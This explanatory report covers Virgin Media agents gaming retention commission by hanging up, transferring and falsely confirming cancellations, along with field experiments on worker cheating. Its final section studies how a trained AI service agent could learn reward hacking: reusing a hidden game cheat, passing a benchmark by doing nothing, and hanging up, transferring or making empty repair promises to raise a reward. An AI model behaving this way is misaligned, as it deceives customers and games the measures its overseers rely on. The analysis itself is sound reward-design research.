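The regulator received 1,881 complaints from Virgin Media customers who had trouble canceling. At least 649 were clearly about phone calls and described the two-tier process, at least one of five agent behaviors, or both. At least 121 mentioned the two-tier process. The counts for the five behaviors overlap because many customers described more than one.

| What the agent did | Complaints (at least) | Why no cancellation followed |
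|---|---|---|
| Ended the call early | 344 | The customer had to ring again |
| Transferred the caller needlessly or repeatedly | 191 | The next department often couldn't cancel either |
| Kept making offers after a clear request to cancel | 143 | Some customers accepted or gave up |
| Agreed to cancel but never entered it | 134 | The customer believed the contract had ended |
| Left the caller on hold needlessly or for too long | 94 | Some customers hung up |

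Customers might not learn until their next bill that an agent hadn't entered their cancellation. One customer asked to cancel in January 2023, after the price had risen to £75 a month, and switched to another provider, but found some weeks later that Virgin Media had charged another £150. In another case the company offered a refund of more than £300 because an agent had failed to process a cancellation five months earlier. Of the 649 complainants, 36 had their bank stop the payments because they couldn't cancel with the company, which could damage their credit record. Another 28 gave up or could not switch.

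These counts are minimums. Ofcom found another 200 complaints that described similar trouble but left unclear how the customer had contacted the company or exactly what had gone wrong, and most customers who have a bad call never write to a regulator. However, a caller whose line goes dead can't tell whether the agent hung up. Virgin Media's own reviews attributed dropped calls to both agents and network faults, so the 344 complaints probably include some calls dropped by network faults.

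Call recordings give better evidence about holds. One customer's recordings contained six holds, the longest lasting seven minutes. Another customer spent more than 30 minutes on hold across two recorded calls, and the agents gave no clear reason. They may have hoped the customer would give up, or they may have wanted a rest.

### What the agents earned commission for

Commission depended mainly on three targets. The first was retention, which Virgin Media called "churn." For second-tier agents, retention meant the share of conversations in which they did not book a cancellation, so a caller counted as retained even if the agent cut them off or sent them to another department. The target was between 85 and 91 percent.

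The second target was revenue, which compared the value of the customer's package before and after the call. Until September 2024, a call that left the package unchanged counted as retaining 100 percent of revenue. An agent who hung up on a customer therefore got full credit on both measures. These two measures carried the most weight, usually 40 or 50 percent each.

The third target was the number or share of customers who signed a new contract. For most of the period, second-tier agents were supposed to get a new contract on 29 to 46 percent of calls. This target gave them a reason to sell, but a customer who left and a customer who was cut off both counted as no sale.

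The retention target was hard to meet by persuasion alone. Only 29 percent of second-tier calls ended in a new contract, so an agent with that rate and a target of 88 percent needed another 59 percent of callers to neither sign a new contract nor cancel. Many would do so for ordinary reasons, such as calling with a billing question. But an agent whose callers were unusually determined to cancel had few honest ways to reach the target.

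The retention target capped the share of callers that first-tier agents could transfer to the second tier at between 22 and 31 percent. Transferring the call was the only proper way to help a customer who was set on leaving, but every such transfer counted against the agent. Ofcom called these limits "arbitrarily low" because Virgin Media did not base them on how many callers asked to cancel.

Agents who missed the retention target by more than 4 percent lost half of the commission they had earned under all three targets, and those who missed it by more than 5 percent lost all of it. Agents who beat any target by at least 5.5 percent could earn up to 250 percent of the normal commission for that target. Agents who kept missing their targets could face disciplinary action.

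### An agent with 17 determined callers

Suppose a second-tier agent has a retention target of 88 percent and takes 100 calls in a month, 17 of them from callers who insist on leaving. The agent would earn £200 if no penalty applied. Cancelling all 17 contracts gives a retention rate of 83 percent. Cutting off three of those callers and cancelling the other 14 contracts raises the rate to 86 percent.

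The decision gives the penalty thresholds as "%", which could mean percentage points or a percentage of the target. An agent with a rate of 83 percent is 5 points below the 88 percent target, so they lose half the commission if the thresholds are in points. If the thresholds are a percentage of the target, the agent is 5.7 percent below it and loses all the commission.

| | Cancels all 17 | Cancels 14, cuts off 3 |
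|---|---|---|
| Retention rate | 83% | 86% |
| Shortfall in percentage points | 5 | 2 |
| Shortfall as a share of the target | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Commission if thresholds are in points | £100 | £200 |
| Commission if thresholds are a share of the target | £0 | £200 |

An agent gains £100 or £200 from three hang-ups, before any deductions for getting caught. The example assumes that an agent who just misses the target still earns the full £200. If a near miss paid somewhat less, the agent would gain less but would still avoid the penalty on the whole commission.

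When the three customers ring back, they will probably reach a colleague, who must either book the cancellations or avoid them too. If the colleague books them, the two agents together have taken 103 calls and canceled 17 contracts, a retention rate of 83.5 percent. That is slightly higher than if the first agent had canceled all 17 on the first call, because the three repeat calls add to the total.

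The same calculation applies to first-tier agents. If an agent has a transfer limit of 25 percent and 31 out of 100 callers are set on leaving, transferring them all would put the agent 6 points over the limit, and the agent would earn no commission. The agent could get under the limit by sending some of those callers to customer services or to the team for people moving house, since the limit covered only transfers to the second tier.

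### Why the deductions didn't deter agents

Virgin Media did deduct commission to discourage this. The largest deduction was for repeat calls. The company measured the share of an agent's calls after which the customer did not call any team again within seven days. It also counted a call as a repeat if the customer was transferred more than once. An agent who missed the target by 1 percent lost 10 percent of total commission, and missing it by 4 percent or more took away 30 percent.

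The target for second-tier agents was 72 to 75 percent, so at least a quarter of an agent's callers could ring back before the agent lost any money. Between November 2022 and September 2024, repeats made up about 19 percent of second-tier calls. If Virgin Media calculated that figure the same way as the target, the average agent could have had about six more repeats in every 100 calls without a deduction. The three callers in the example would raise the agent's repeats from 19 to 22, still without a deduction.

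The repeat-call target did limit more extreme gaming. To beat the 88 percent target by enough for the higher commission rate, the agent would have to avoid about 11 of the 17 cancellations. If all 11 customers rang back within a week, repeats would reach 30 in 100 calls, and the agent would lose 10 to 30 percent of total commission. Some agents did miss the repeat-call target. In January 2024 Virgin Media told agents that dropped calls were harming it.

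Like other repeat-call measures, this one missed customers who gave up, and it could miss those who called back only when the next bill arrived. A single transfer to the wrong department did not count unless the customer called again.

Colleagues could report a second-tier agent who had failed to process a cancellation on an earlier call. Each report that a team manager upheld cost the agent 5 percent of commission, or £10 in the example. If managers upheld reports for all three hang-ups, the agent would still keep £170. An agent who also lost the full 30 percent for repeat calls would keep £110, which is more than the £100 or nothing they would earn by canceling all 17 contracts.

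Managers upheld only about 27,500 of the more than 93,000 reports that agents submitted during the period. Virgin Media said that 30 percent of the rejected reports were duplicates or had expired in the system because of missing or wrong information, which leaves about 46,000 that failed for other reasons. The company suggested that some agents had made unjustified reports to benefit from a "clawback" of commission. But when it ended the clawback in November 2023, the share of reports upheld rose only from 19 percent to an average of 22 percent, which suggests that unjustified claims for clawback were not the main reason.

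Team managers had an interest in rejecting reports because their commission depended on their team's results. Virgin Media replied that an upheld report did not change the team figures used to calculate a manager's pay. Ofcom accepted this but argued that managers still gained when agents kept their retention rates high by these means. The upheld reports are the most direct evidence that agents failed to process cancellations, although they also cover online chats and include some honest mistakes. Almost 3,500 agents had more than one upheld report against them.

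A third deduction favored agents who falsely told customers that their contracts were canceled over agents who canceled contracts without recording the lost customer. Agents had to enter each cancellation in one system, which ended the service, and record it in another, which tracked sales. Virgin Media took 5 percent of commission for cancellations that appeared only in the first system, so agents who entered nothing in either system avoided the deduction.

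### What training and quality audits missed

New agents took mandatory courses on topics such as saving customers and processing cancellations. None of the courses told them not to hang up on a customer or put one on hold to delay a cancellation. Virgin Media told Ofcom that the courses taught agents to handle calls well, so that they would not need to drop them. This assumes that agents dropped calls because they lacked skill, but an agent who hangs up to protect a commission already knows how to cancel the contract.

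Optional online modules gave more specific advice. One, introduced in July 2022, told agents to stop trying to keep customers who had made clear they wanted to leave. Agents completed it 934 times in the whole period, although 1,153 agents worked on retention in November 2023 alone and many others came and went. Some may have read it without marking it as complete. The module on dropped calls told agents to ring the customer back but did not forbid them to end calls deliberately.

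The outside firm scored four to six calls per agent each month. It chose them from calls that agents had recorded as either a customer kept or a contract canceled. The scoring form had no item for needless transfers or dropped calls. Until January 2023 it had an item for avoiding calls or cancellations, but the scorers never recorded anything under it. Virgin Media explained that "by definition, none of these calls were avoided," since each already had one of the two outcomes. That explanation relied on the agents' records being accurate, but a call that an agent had cut off to avoid a cancellation could count as a customer kept.

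The form also had an item for whether the agent had let the customer leave without obstruction. In 2022 the scorers applied it only to calls in which the agent canceled the contract, about 14 percent of second-tier calls. From 2023 they also applied it to calls that ended in a new contract. They never applied it to calls that ended with neither a cancellation nor a new contract, where obstruction was most likely. Agents failed the item in only 0.8 percent of checks, but that rate is a poor measure of how often they obstructed customers.

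Agents did much worse on holds, failing 23 percent of checks. But the item covered only whether they had warned the customer and returned at least every 180 seconds, not whether the hold was necessary. According to notes from one meeting with the scorers, agents could pass by singing or murmuring to show they were still there. An agent who warned the customer could therefore keep them waiting for half an hour and pass by speaking every three minutes.

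Repeated failures rarely led to formal action. Under Virgin Media's rules, an agent who failed the same item three times was supposed to get a formal improvement plan. The scorers found 4,750 cases of agents failing a relevant item at least three times in three months, but the company could document only ten formal actions, one of which involved an improvement plan. Some agents had left before managers acted, new agents were exempt, one plan could cover several failures, and some records no longer existed. Ofcom concluded that these reasons could not explain the whole gap.

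The outsourcing firms had considerable freedom in how they disciplined agents. In April 2023 the larger one stopped using repeated failures on holds as a trigger for improvement plans, without asking Virgin Media for approval. Two of the ten formal actions ended in dismissal. One agent had repeatedly transferred customers to customer services to avoid canceling their contracts, and another, still on probation, had dropped calls and sent customers to the wrong departments.

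In late June 2024 Virgin Media began alerting managers when an agent had three or more calls of under 30 seconds in a day. In ten weeks it sent about 7,200 alerts, covering more than 900 agents and at least 21,600 short calls. The company found that agents hanging up was one of the main causes but did not say how many of the calls ended this way. At the average rate for the whole period, agents would have handled about 870,000 calls in ten weeks, of which 21,600 is about 2.5 percent. The Israeli bank's records suggest that ordinary faults and wrong numbers could produce a similar rate.

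A 30-second limit is also better suited to catching agents who hang up to get a rest, since they can end the call at once. An agent who wants to avoid a cancellation first has to learn that the customer wants one. Many complainants said that the line went dead after they had passed the security checks and turned down an offer, by which time the call would have lasted too long to trigger an alert.

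### How many calls agents mishandled

Ofcom inferred from call totals that agents probably mishandled "millions of calls." Besides the 5.6 million calls without a clear outcome, it counted 2.3 million in which the customer was transferred more than once or called again within seven days, and 1.7 million transfers to other departments. The three groups overlap, the second and third are partly estimated, and each includes calls that agents handled properly. Ofcom judged that "many" calls in each group involved obstruction. The firmest large number is the 1.2 million calls transferred from the first tier to the second, but those transfers were company procedure and did not require any agent to misbehave.

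Virgin Media's own reviews found much less. In March 2023 the larger outsourcing firm examined 525 repeat calls and blamed nearly 44 percent on agents' behavior. It attributed 7 percent of those, about 16 calls, to agents avoiding a transfer or cancellation. Between January 2024 and March 2025, the firm that scored calls examined nearly 18,500 more and found 58 in which an agent should have booked a cancellation but did not. At that rate, there would have been about 36,500 such calls over the whole period.

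Both reviews probably missed cases. The second looked for only one of the five behaviors, ran partly after the new pay rules began, and relied on the firm whose routine scoring had missed so much. But the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 50, and nobody has checked a random sample of the 5.6 million calls without a clear outcome to see which is closer to the truth.

The evidence that commission caused the behavior is also indirect. Ofcom relied on the pay rules, the complaints and the company's weak checks. It did not compare agents just below the retention target with those safely above it, which would have been a strong test. Each of the five behaviors lets the agent avoid booking a cancellation, as one would expect if agents were protecting their retention rates. But some of the dropped calls may have come from agents who were tired or disliked arguing with customers.

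### When the retention target went

The larger outsourcing firm had already seen a problem with the pay rules in March 2023. It recommended a commission structure that "drives the correct behaviours" and suggested paying agents extra for a low rate of repeat calls. Virgin Media responded by cutting the weight of the first tier's retention target from 50 to 40 percent in August 2023 and to 30 percent in January 2024, but it left the target itself much as it was. Lowering the weight does little if agents who miss the target can still lose their whole commission.

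On September 1, 2024, Virgin Media stopped paying commission for retention. Revenue now counted only when the customer signed a new contract, and agents could earn more for a low rate of repeat calls. The company said the change "prevents any unintentional incentive to avoid booking disconnections," a near admission that the old rules had created one. Ofcom concluded that the company had either missed the problem earlier or noticed it and failed to act.

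Under the new rules, the agent in the example would gain nothing by cutting off the three callers. Cancellations and dropped calls both count as calls without a new contract, and a dropped call is more likely to lead to a repeat call. But the rules give agents a stronger reason to book contracts that the customer has not clearly agreed to. Virgin Media could already take away an agent's whole commission for sales fraud, but someone has to discover the fraud first.

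Later figures, including complaints, can't show how much the new pay rules changed agents' behavior, because the industry launched One Touch Switch on September 12, eleven days after the rules took effect. Under One Touch Switch, the new provider arranges the move, so the customer no longer has to call the old one. Virgin Media says most cancellations now happen this way.

In November 2025 the company said it was merging the two tiers so that every retention agent could cancel a contract. It had trained more than 600 first-tier agents to do so and reported 72 percent fewer transfers within the retention team. With the tiers merged, a customer no longer has to speak to a second agent to cancel, however agents are paid.

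The £28 million fine goes to the Treasury. Ofcom also gave Virgin Media six months to check that every affected customer who complained had received the compensation or other remedy they were due. Customers who gave up without complaining are harder to find, because their records may show only a call after which they stayed. Ofcom took the difficulty of repaying these customers into account when it set the fine. It estimated that the company gained millions of pounds from obstructing cancellations.

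## Which agents game their targets, why, and what stops them?

Virgin Media's pay rules gave every retention agent a reason to avoid cancellations, yet some agents presumably processed them anyway. Ofcom's evidence doesn't show why those agents stayed honest. Two field experiments come closer to explaining this, because the employer deliberately changed the checks on agents, or their pay, and then counted how often agents lied. The agents in both were fundraisers who phoned people to ask for donations, so their goal was pledges rather than short calls.

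### Cutting back the checks

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment that a fundraising company ran in 1994 at its 16 call centers. The company paid agents a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges. It paid the bonus before the donors sent any money, so an agent could earn more by reporting pledges that nobody had made.

To catch invented pledges, the company rang back a share of the donors within hours. It stopped counting any bad pledges towards the agent's bonus but rarely did more, because donors sometimes change their minds. If the company checks one pledge in ten, an agent who invents ten loses credit for only one on average, so the penalty was weak. But an agent with unusually many bad pledges could eventually lose the job.

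Each check cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to make as few as possible. The company had already cut the share of pledges it checked from 25 percent to 10. In June it cut the share to 5 percent at 12 centers. At the other four it checked 25 percent but passed on only some of the results, so that it seemed to be checking far fewer. At center D it passed on none. Neither the agents nor their supervisors knew about the experiment.

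The company called a pledge suspicious if the phone number was dead, or if the person denied pledging or had only asked for information. The table covers the 156 agents who had filled in a survey just before the experiment. Agents heard about bad pledges at the end of each week, so none of them could have noticed the change until the first week was over.

| Center | Agents | Apparent share checked | Suspicious pledges, first week | Suspicious pledges, next week | Agents whose number rose |
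|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2% | 32 | 11 | 4 |
| B | 50 | 5% | 41 | 54 | 11 |
| C | 27 | 10% (no change) | 17 | 28 | 9 |
| D | 39 | 0% | 81 | 124 | 16 |

The number of suspicious pledges rose by half at center D, while the total for the other three centers hardly changed, from 90 to 93. The number of pledges that donors had changed their minds about did not rise at center D, which suggests that agents lied about the extra suspicious pledges rather than having bad luck. But center D's agents were not typical, because they already had far more suspicious pledges than the others in the first week, before they could have noticed anything.

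The longer records show the same pattern. Across all 16 centers, there were about 3 more suspicious pledges per 100 verified ones in weeks after a week without checks than in weeks after checks on 25 percent. The average over the whole period was about 2 per 100.

Agents reacted surprisingly fast, within a week or two. Nagin and colleagues estimate that an agent who invents four pledges a week, at a company that checks one in ten, has a one-in-four chance of hearing about no suspicious pledges in a given week, so the agent can infer little from one such week. But the chance that three such agents all hear of none is under 2 percent, so if they compare notes and none has heard of any, they can guess that the company has stopped checking.

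### The agents who did not respond

When the checks seemed to stop, 16 of the 39 agents at center D (41 percent) reported more suspicious pledges and 23 did not. Some of the 16 would probably have done so anyway. At center C, where nothing had changed, a third of the agents reported more in the second week, and at the three other centers together about one in five did. A rough estimate is that the missing checks changed the behavior of one in five agents at center D.

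Cheating was also concentrated among a few agents. Over the following weeks, the typical agent had almost no suspicious pledges, while the company found between 3 and 10 a week for an agent near the top of the range. With so weak a penalty, the company would have found much more cheating if its agents were the "rational cheaters" economists often assume, who cheat whenever the gain exceeds the expected cost.

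The survey asked agents whether the company cared about them, whether it took advantage of them and whether it was a good place to work. Among agents with below-average opinions of the company, each suspicious pledge that the company kept quiet about was associated with 1.6 more the next week, compared with 0.9 among agents with better opinions. Agents who feel fairly treated may find it harder to cheat their employer, but the survey can't rule out that people inclined to cheat think badly of the company to justify it.

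Fear of losing the job did not restrain agents as expected. Agents who said they would struggle to find a similar job had the most to lose, yet they responded more strongly to the missing checks (1.3) than agents who thought it would be easy (0.7). Nagin and colleagues speculate that people with poor self-control know that employers don't want them. Agents with few other options may also have needed the bonus more. Agents with one suspicious pledge in the week before the experiment earned $41 a month more than agents with none, about 5 percent of their pay.

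The company did not assign agents to centers at random. It paid little more than other local employers, turnover was high, and agents spoke to each donor only once. Agents with better jobs or regular customers might have cheated less.

### Paying agents to beat each other

Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, varied how agents were paid rather than how they were checked. They hired 81 people through a Chicago job board to call potential donors for a charity for one two-and-a-half-hour shift. They assigned applicants to pay schemes at random and told agents their scheme only when they arrived.

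Each agent worked through a paper list that alternated two "cold" numbers from the phone book with one "warm" number, belonging to someone who had donated in the past three years. Agents had to call every number in order because the charity wanted new donors, although only 0.6 percent of cold calls produced a pledge, compared with 7.1 percent of warm calls.

An agent could save time by skipping the cold numbers and ticking a false result. Ticking "disconnected" or "wrong number" removed the number from the list. Ticking "no answer" left it for an agent on the next shift, who was a rival for the bonus in the competitive schemes. The researchers called a false "no answer" sabotage. They found both kinds of false result by comparing the lists with the phone records after the agents had gone home.

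| Pay per hour | Agents | Average cost per hour | Lied about a skipped cold number | Left one for the next agent (sabotage) | Removed one from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 16 | $12 | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| $8, plus $8 for the better of two agents | 16 | $12 | 94% | 63% | 69% |
| $16, plus $8 for the better of two agents | 32 | $20 | 69% | 47% | 50% |

The percentages count agents who did these things at least once. The contest nearly doubled the share who lied, from 8 of 16 agents to 15. Men reacted to it more strongly than women, but that comparison is based on only a handful of people.

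Half of the agents on the flat wage also lied, although it didn't raise their pay. Flory and colleagues suggest that people like to look good anyway, or that some of the entries were mistakes. Boredom or a dislike of calling strangers would also explain it.

In the third scheme, the agents learned on arrival that the charity would pay them $8 an hour more than advertised, whether they won or lost. Of these agents, 69 percent lied, compared with 94 percent in the plain contest. That difference is borderline statistically significant, and neither kind of lie fell significantly on its own. The researchers conclude that the extra money brought misbehavior back to about the level under the flat wage. But 69 percent is still well above the flat wage's 50 percent, and the groups are too small to show that the two schemes lead to equal misbehavior.

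The higher pay, an extra $20 per agent for the shift, seems to have been worth it that evening. Seventeen of the 32 agents who received it brought in at least one actual donation, compared with 2 of the 16 on the flat wage, and the researchers estimate that they raised $296 more per agent. A few large gifts made up much of the money, though, so another evening could have turned out differently.

Another 17 agents could choose between the flat wage and the plain contest, and 16 chose the flat wage. They may have disliked competing or wanted all their money that night, because the charity paid the contest bonus a few days later.

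### Resentment, and following the team

Some agents behave badly at a cost to themselves. Coviello, Deserranno and Persico (2020), in *Counterproductive Worker Behavior After a Pay Cut*, studied two call centers of a large American retailer, where 434 sales agents earned commission on their sales minus refunds. The commission rate depended partly on the share of calls that ended in a sale. In mid-2014, when its shops were losing money, the retailer raised the shares needed for the higher rates from 27 to 30 percent and from 37 to 40 percent. This cut agents' commission for the same work by 13 percent. Another 531 workers at the same centers, who sold parts and handled complaints for an almost entirely fixed wage that didn't change, served as a comparison group.

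Within two weeks, the share of sales that ended in a refund rose by 5.8 percentage points, or 64 percent, among the sales agents relative to the others. The agents sold as much as before and spent as long on each call, but customers returned more of the goods. The agents' commission per hour fell by 28 percent, and Coviello and colleagues attribute about half of that to the refunds.

This made the agents' own figures worse, so it was not metric gaming. Agents who wanted to work less for less money could have let their sales drop, but these agents did the work of selling and then lost the commission. The managers believed that agents sold the wrong parts on purpose to get the old rates back. Agents may also have stopped taking care over which part the customer needed, and the researchers accept that they can't prove the motive.

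The agents probably weren't pushing doubtful sales. The new rules gave them a reason to, since a sale counted toward the share of successful calls even if the customer later returned the item, but that share did not rise.

Loyalty to the company may have restrained some agents. Agents with more than about two and a half years in the job increased their refund rate by 22 percent and were no more likely to quit. Newer agents increased it by 84 percent, and their rate of quitting doubled. Long service may also reflect things other than loyalty, such as better knowledge of the parts.

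Agents also copied each other. Those who had not increased their refunds in the first two weeks were more likely to do so later if many of their teammates already had. Quitting showed no clear pattern of this kind. Refunds rose even among agents whose results did not fall between the old and new thresholds. These agents may have acted out of solidarity or because they expected to lose money in a later month.

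### Forty-five hours on the line to himself

Agents who avoid calls altogether often say they needed a break. *Telstra worker fired for calling himself 236 times* (Information Age, 2026) describes a 26-year-old agent at the telephone company Telstra who rang his own mobile phone 236 times during his shifts over six months, for a total of about 45 hours. He worked full-time from home, and some of the calls he answered came from priority customers with potentially urgent needs. In November 2026 Australia's Fair Work Commission, which rules on unfair dismissals, upheld his firing.

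The agent's calls to himself averaged 11 minutes each and took up a little under two hours a week. During them he could not answer customers, and afterwards he often stayed in after-call work for long periods with no notes to write. Telstra found the calls during routine monitoring in March and dismissed him the same month.

He told the company that he had been dealing with technical faults, answering the door, taking extra breaks because of stress, and completing online training. The Commission found that he knew the proper procedure for each of these, and that even a worthy reason, such as training, didn't excuse the calls. He admitted prolonged call avoidance but denied that it was deliberate. He avoided calls for months before he was dismissed. His case shows that the threat of losing a job doesn't always deter an agent who expects to get away with it.

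Many call-center workers report the kind of stress he claimed. For *Making call center jobs better* (2020), Doellgast and O'Brady surveyed 2,100 members of the Communications Workers of America union in December 2017. More than half felt emotionally drained by their work every day. Over 70 percent thought their performance measures were unreasonable and that they had too little time between calls. About 70 percent said managers used monitoring mainly to discipline people, and about half thought poor performance was likely to lead to layoffs.

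Agents in those conditions might well game a target out of fear or exhaustion, but the survey did not ask about gaming. The union commissioned the report, and about 5 percent of its members at the main employers replied. Stressed members may have been more likely to reply. Respondents thought better of their supervisors than of the system, and 68 percent said their supervisor treated them with respect.

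### What holds agents back

In both experiments, agents passed up easy chances to gain. The Chicago agents in the contest could have ruined a rival's list by striking off warm numbers they had not yet called, which was the most effective sabotage open to them and took only a tick. Across all the schemes, agents struck off 0.6 percent of the warm numbers they left undialed. Conscience is the obvious explanation, though some agents may not have thought of the tactic.

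The Chicago agents could have invented pledges, as agents did at the fundraising company, but sympathy for the people they called may also have discouraged them. The charity would have sent pledge cards to people who had agreed to nothing, and Flory and colleagues think the agents may not have wanted to bother people or damage the charity's relations with its donors. But skipping cold numbers was also an easier way to get ahead than inventing pledges. Agents in the contest had slightly more pledges that came to nothing than those on the flat wage (1.6 against 1.1 each). Chance could easily have produced that difference, and 16 agents per scheme are too few to reveal a small amount of invention.

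Agents in an ordinary call center have a harder time sympathizing with customers. About 80 percent of the union members said customers often blamed them for things beyond their control.

In the Chicago experiment, the sign of pride or goodwill was whether agents wrote comments on the list that might help later agents, such as a better time to ring, though they got no reward for it. Among agents given the surprise pay rise, 88 percent wrote at least one, compared with 63 percent in the plain contest. Many agents elsewhere have little to take pride in, since 64 percent of those in the union survey had to follow a company script word for word or with only slight changes.

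None of these studies measured the effect of shame. At the fundraising company, supervisors also saw the weekly reports of bad pledges, so an agent caught inventing one was embarrassed as well as losing money. Both penalties disappeared when the reports stopped, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The Telstra agent worked at home, where no colleague could see what he was doing.

### How many checks are worth paying for

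The fundraising company's results strongly support doing some checks, but give weaker support for doing many. The estimates for all 16 centers imply that, for every 100 verified pledges, checking 5 percent instead of none prevented about 1.2 suspicious pledges, or about one for every four checks. Going from 5 percent to 25 percent prevented another 1.9, or one for every ten or eleven additional checks. The figures are rough, and the estimate for 2 percent doesn't fit the pattern, since it shows less cheating than at 5 percent. But agents reacted most when they thought nobody was checking at all.

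Checks work only on what the checker can recognize. Virgin Media's auditors scored thousands of calls but skipped those in which obstruction was most likely. More checks could also push agents toward misconduct that looks like bad luck. A fundraiser could press reluctant people into pledges they would soon cancel, and the fundraising company did not treat such cancellations as suspicious. The company mostly reduced its checks during the experiment, so the results can't show whether agents would do this if checks increased.

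Monitoring is also linked to stress. Doellgast and O'Brady found the most stress among agents who reported heavy electronic monitoring, frequent discipline and unreasonable targets. Workers under very high stress were absent 10 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent of the time for those under low stress. These are correlations, and centers with more problems may monitor more as a result.

### Fewer targets, or more of them

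The evidence on dropping personal handle-time targets is indirect. In Chicago, agents on a flat wage lied much less than agents in the contest, at the same average cost, which supports not tying pay to the target. But half of the flat-wage agents still skipped calls, and they raised little money. Dropping a handle-time target would remove one reason to hang up on callers, but agents would still want to rest.

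At the retailer, the workers on a fixed wage sold $193 of goods an hour after refunds, against $170 for the agents on commission, and answered more calls an hour. This shows that people can sell steadily without commission, but not that commission was useless, because the fixed-wage workers had been with the company longer and did a different mix of work.

Other centers keep the target and add more measures to it, which managers call a balanced scorecard. Virgin Media's scheme was a kind of scorecard, and it failed because its deductions were too small. A scorecard needs to ensure that agents can't gain overall by harming the customer. Adding measures doesn't guarantee that, and it requires more monitoring.

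The retailer tried the same kind of fix. Some months after the pay cut, it began halving the commission of agents whose refunds averaged more than 14 percent of sales over several pay periods. The study's data end before this rule began, so its effect is unknown. The average agent earned about $285 in commission every two weeks before the cut, and at that level, going just over 14 percent would have cost the agent about $140 per pay period. An agent near the line would have had a strong reason to talk a customer out of returning the wrong part.

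### Sharing a target with the team

Team targets reduce what one agent can gain by acting alone. In the earlier example, an agent who averaged 6.05 minutes over 800 calls could reach a 6-minute target by cutting off eight callers. If ten such agents shared the target, the team would have to cut off about 73 callers. An agent who did this alone would hang up on 9 percent of their callers, which any list of short calls would reveal. A shared target also removes the reason to leave difficult calls to colleagues on the same team. In the union survey, agents with team-based bonuses reported less stress than those with individual ones.

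But ten agents could still meet the target by cutting off seven or eight callers each, and each agent would then gain if the others kept quiet. The retailer's refunds spread through teams even without a shared bonus. In Lloyd's broadband center a whole team sent callers away on a quiet evening, and Virgin Media's team managers had little reason to look closely because their pay depended on their teams. Team targets work better if someone outside the team does the checking.

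### Treating agents better

Treating agents better is the remedy with the most supporting evidence, but no single piece of that evidence is strong. At the fundraising company, agents who thought well of their employer took less advantage of missing checks, but their opinions weren't randomly assigned, so this is only a correlation. The Chicago pay rise was a proper experiment, but it lasted one evening and raised hourly pay by two-thirds. Agents who receive the higher wage every week may stop seeing it as a gift. In the union survey, the companies with the least stress gave more training and used monitoring more to improve skills than to punish. These practices cost less than a large raise, but this finding is also only a correlation.

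The retailer's records give the best evidence of what unfair treatment costs, because the pay cut was sudden and did not apply to a comparable group. The company saved $2.78 an hour in pay for each sales agent. Coviello and colleagues estimate that it lost $3.33 an hour in profit on returned goods. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it does not include the cost of handling the returns and replacing the agents who quit.

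## Which of these practices would a learning agent find, and which need human motives?

The retailer's sales agents lost commission when customers sent back the wrong parts, so resentment explains their behavior better than any target does. A learning agent has no pay to lose, so it would not have that motive. But hanging up on callers whose problems take a long time to solve improves average handle time, so a system trained on that measure could learn to do it too.

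### What has to be true first

Training can lead a system to adopt a practice when four conditions hold. The system must be able to carry out the practice. It must sometimes do so before being rewarded for it, because training strengthens behavior the system already shows. The practice must increase the reward within the episode, or within the window the reward covers. Any losses it causes elsewhere in the reward must not exceed that increase.

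A learning agent's tools largely determine what it can do. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning agent that answers questions about a bank's referral program, which pays customers for inviting friends. On each turn it can answer, ask a question, hand the customer to a human operator or send the conversation back to general routing. Its seven tools only look up information, so it can't close a ticket early or change a customer's phone number, but it can hand over customers it could have helped.

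Some practices are common before any reward favors them. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports that AI systems handling telecom support tasks with simulated customers fail mainly by giving up too early, so a badly designed reward would have many instances of this behavior to strengthen. Other practices take longer to appear. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), AI systems played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory kept between games and a solution hidden in the environment. They often needed several games to find and use it, and a system that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Nobody trained the systems between games, so the experiment shows how they found the cheat but not how training would affect their use of it.

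A gap in the scoring can also reward a practice. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examines τ-bench, a test of customer-service systems that mostly checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. Some requests require no change to the database, so a program that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail ones. Training a system on that score would reward it for ignoring the customers in those tasks.

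Penalties can cancel such gains if engineers think to include them. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) trains a service model with reward terms for reply length, prohibited wording, business risk and invented facts. Those terms would catch a false promise more easily than a needless transfer. Stoianov and colleagues point out that a system can get a low error rate by answering less, asking more questions or handing customers over, so they also track how often it does each. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each addition to a reward gives the system something new to exploit.

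### A reward for callers who stay away

In this invented example, a learning agent takes calls about broadband faults. Its reward is 1 if the caller does not call back within seven days and 0 if they do, minus w for each minute of the call.

An honest attempt takes 20 minutes and solves 60 percent of cases. Of the callers whose problem remains, 80 percent call back and the rest give up, so 68 percent of all callers don't call back. If the system hangs up after one minute, 70 percent call back. It can also transfer the caller after two minutes, and the center then counts any repeat call against someone else. Or it can spend three minutes promising a repair that nobody has arranged, after which 80 percent of callers don't call back that week.

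| What the system does | Average reward | w = 0 | w = 0.01 | w = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.68 − 20w | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Hang-up | 0.30 − w | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Transfer | 1 − 2w | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Empty promise | 0.80 − 3w | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Hanging up scores higher than an honest attempt when 19w exceeds 0.38, or w exceeds 0.02. At w = 0.02, 50 minutes of call time count as much as one caller's return. The transfer and the empty promise score higher than an honest attempt at every value of w. Removing the penalty on call time would therefore stop the hang-ups but not the transfers and empty promises, which score higher than hanging up.

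A company that based w on its own costs would not be safe either. If every repeat call goes the same way as the first, honest service takes an average of 29 minutes in total per caller, while hanging up takes about 3. Hanging up saves the company time only because callers give up sooner.

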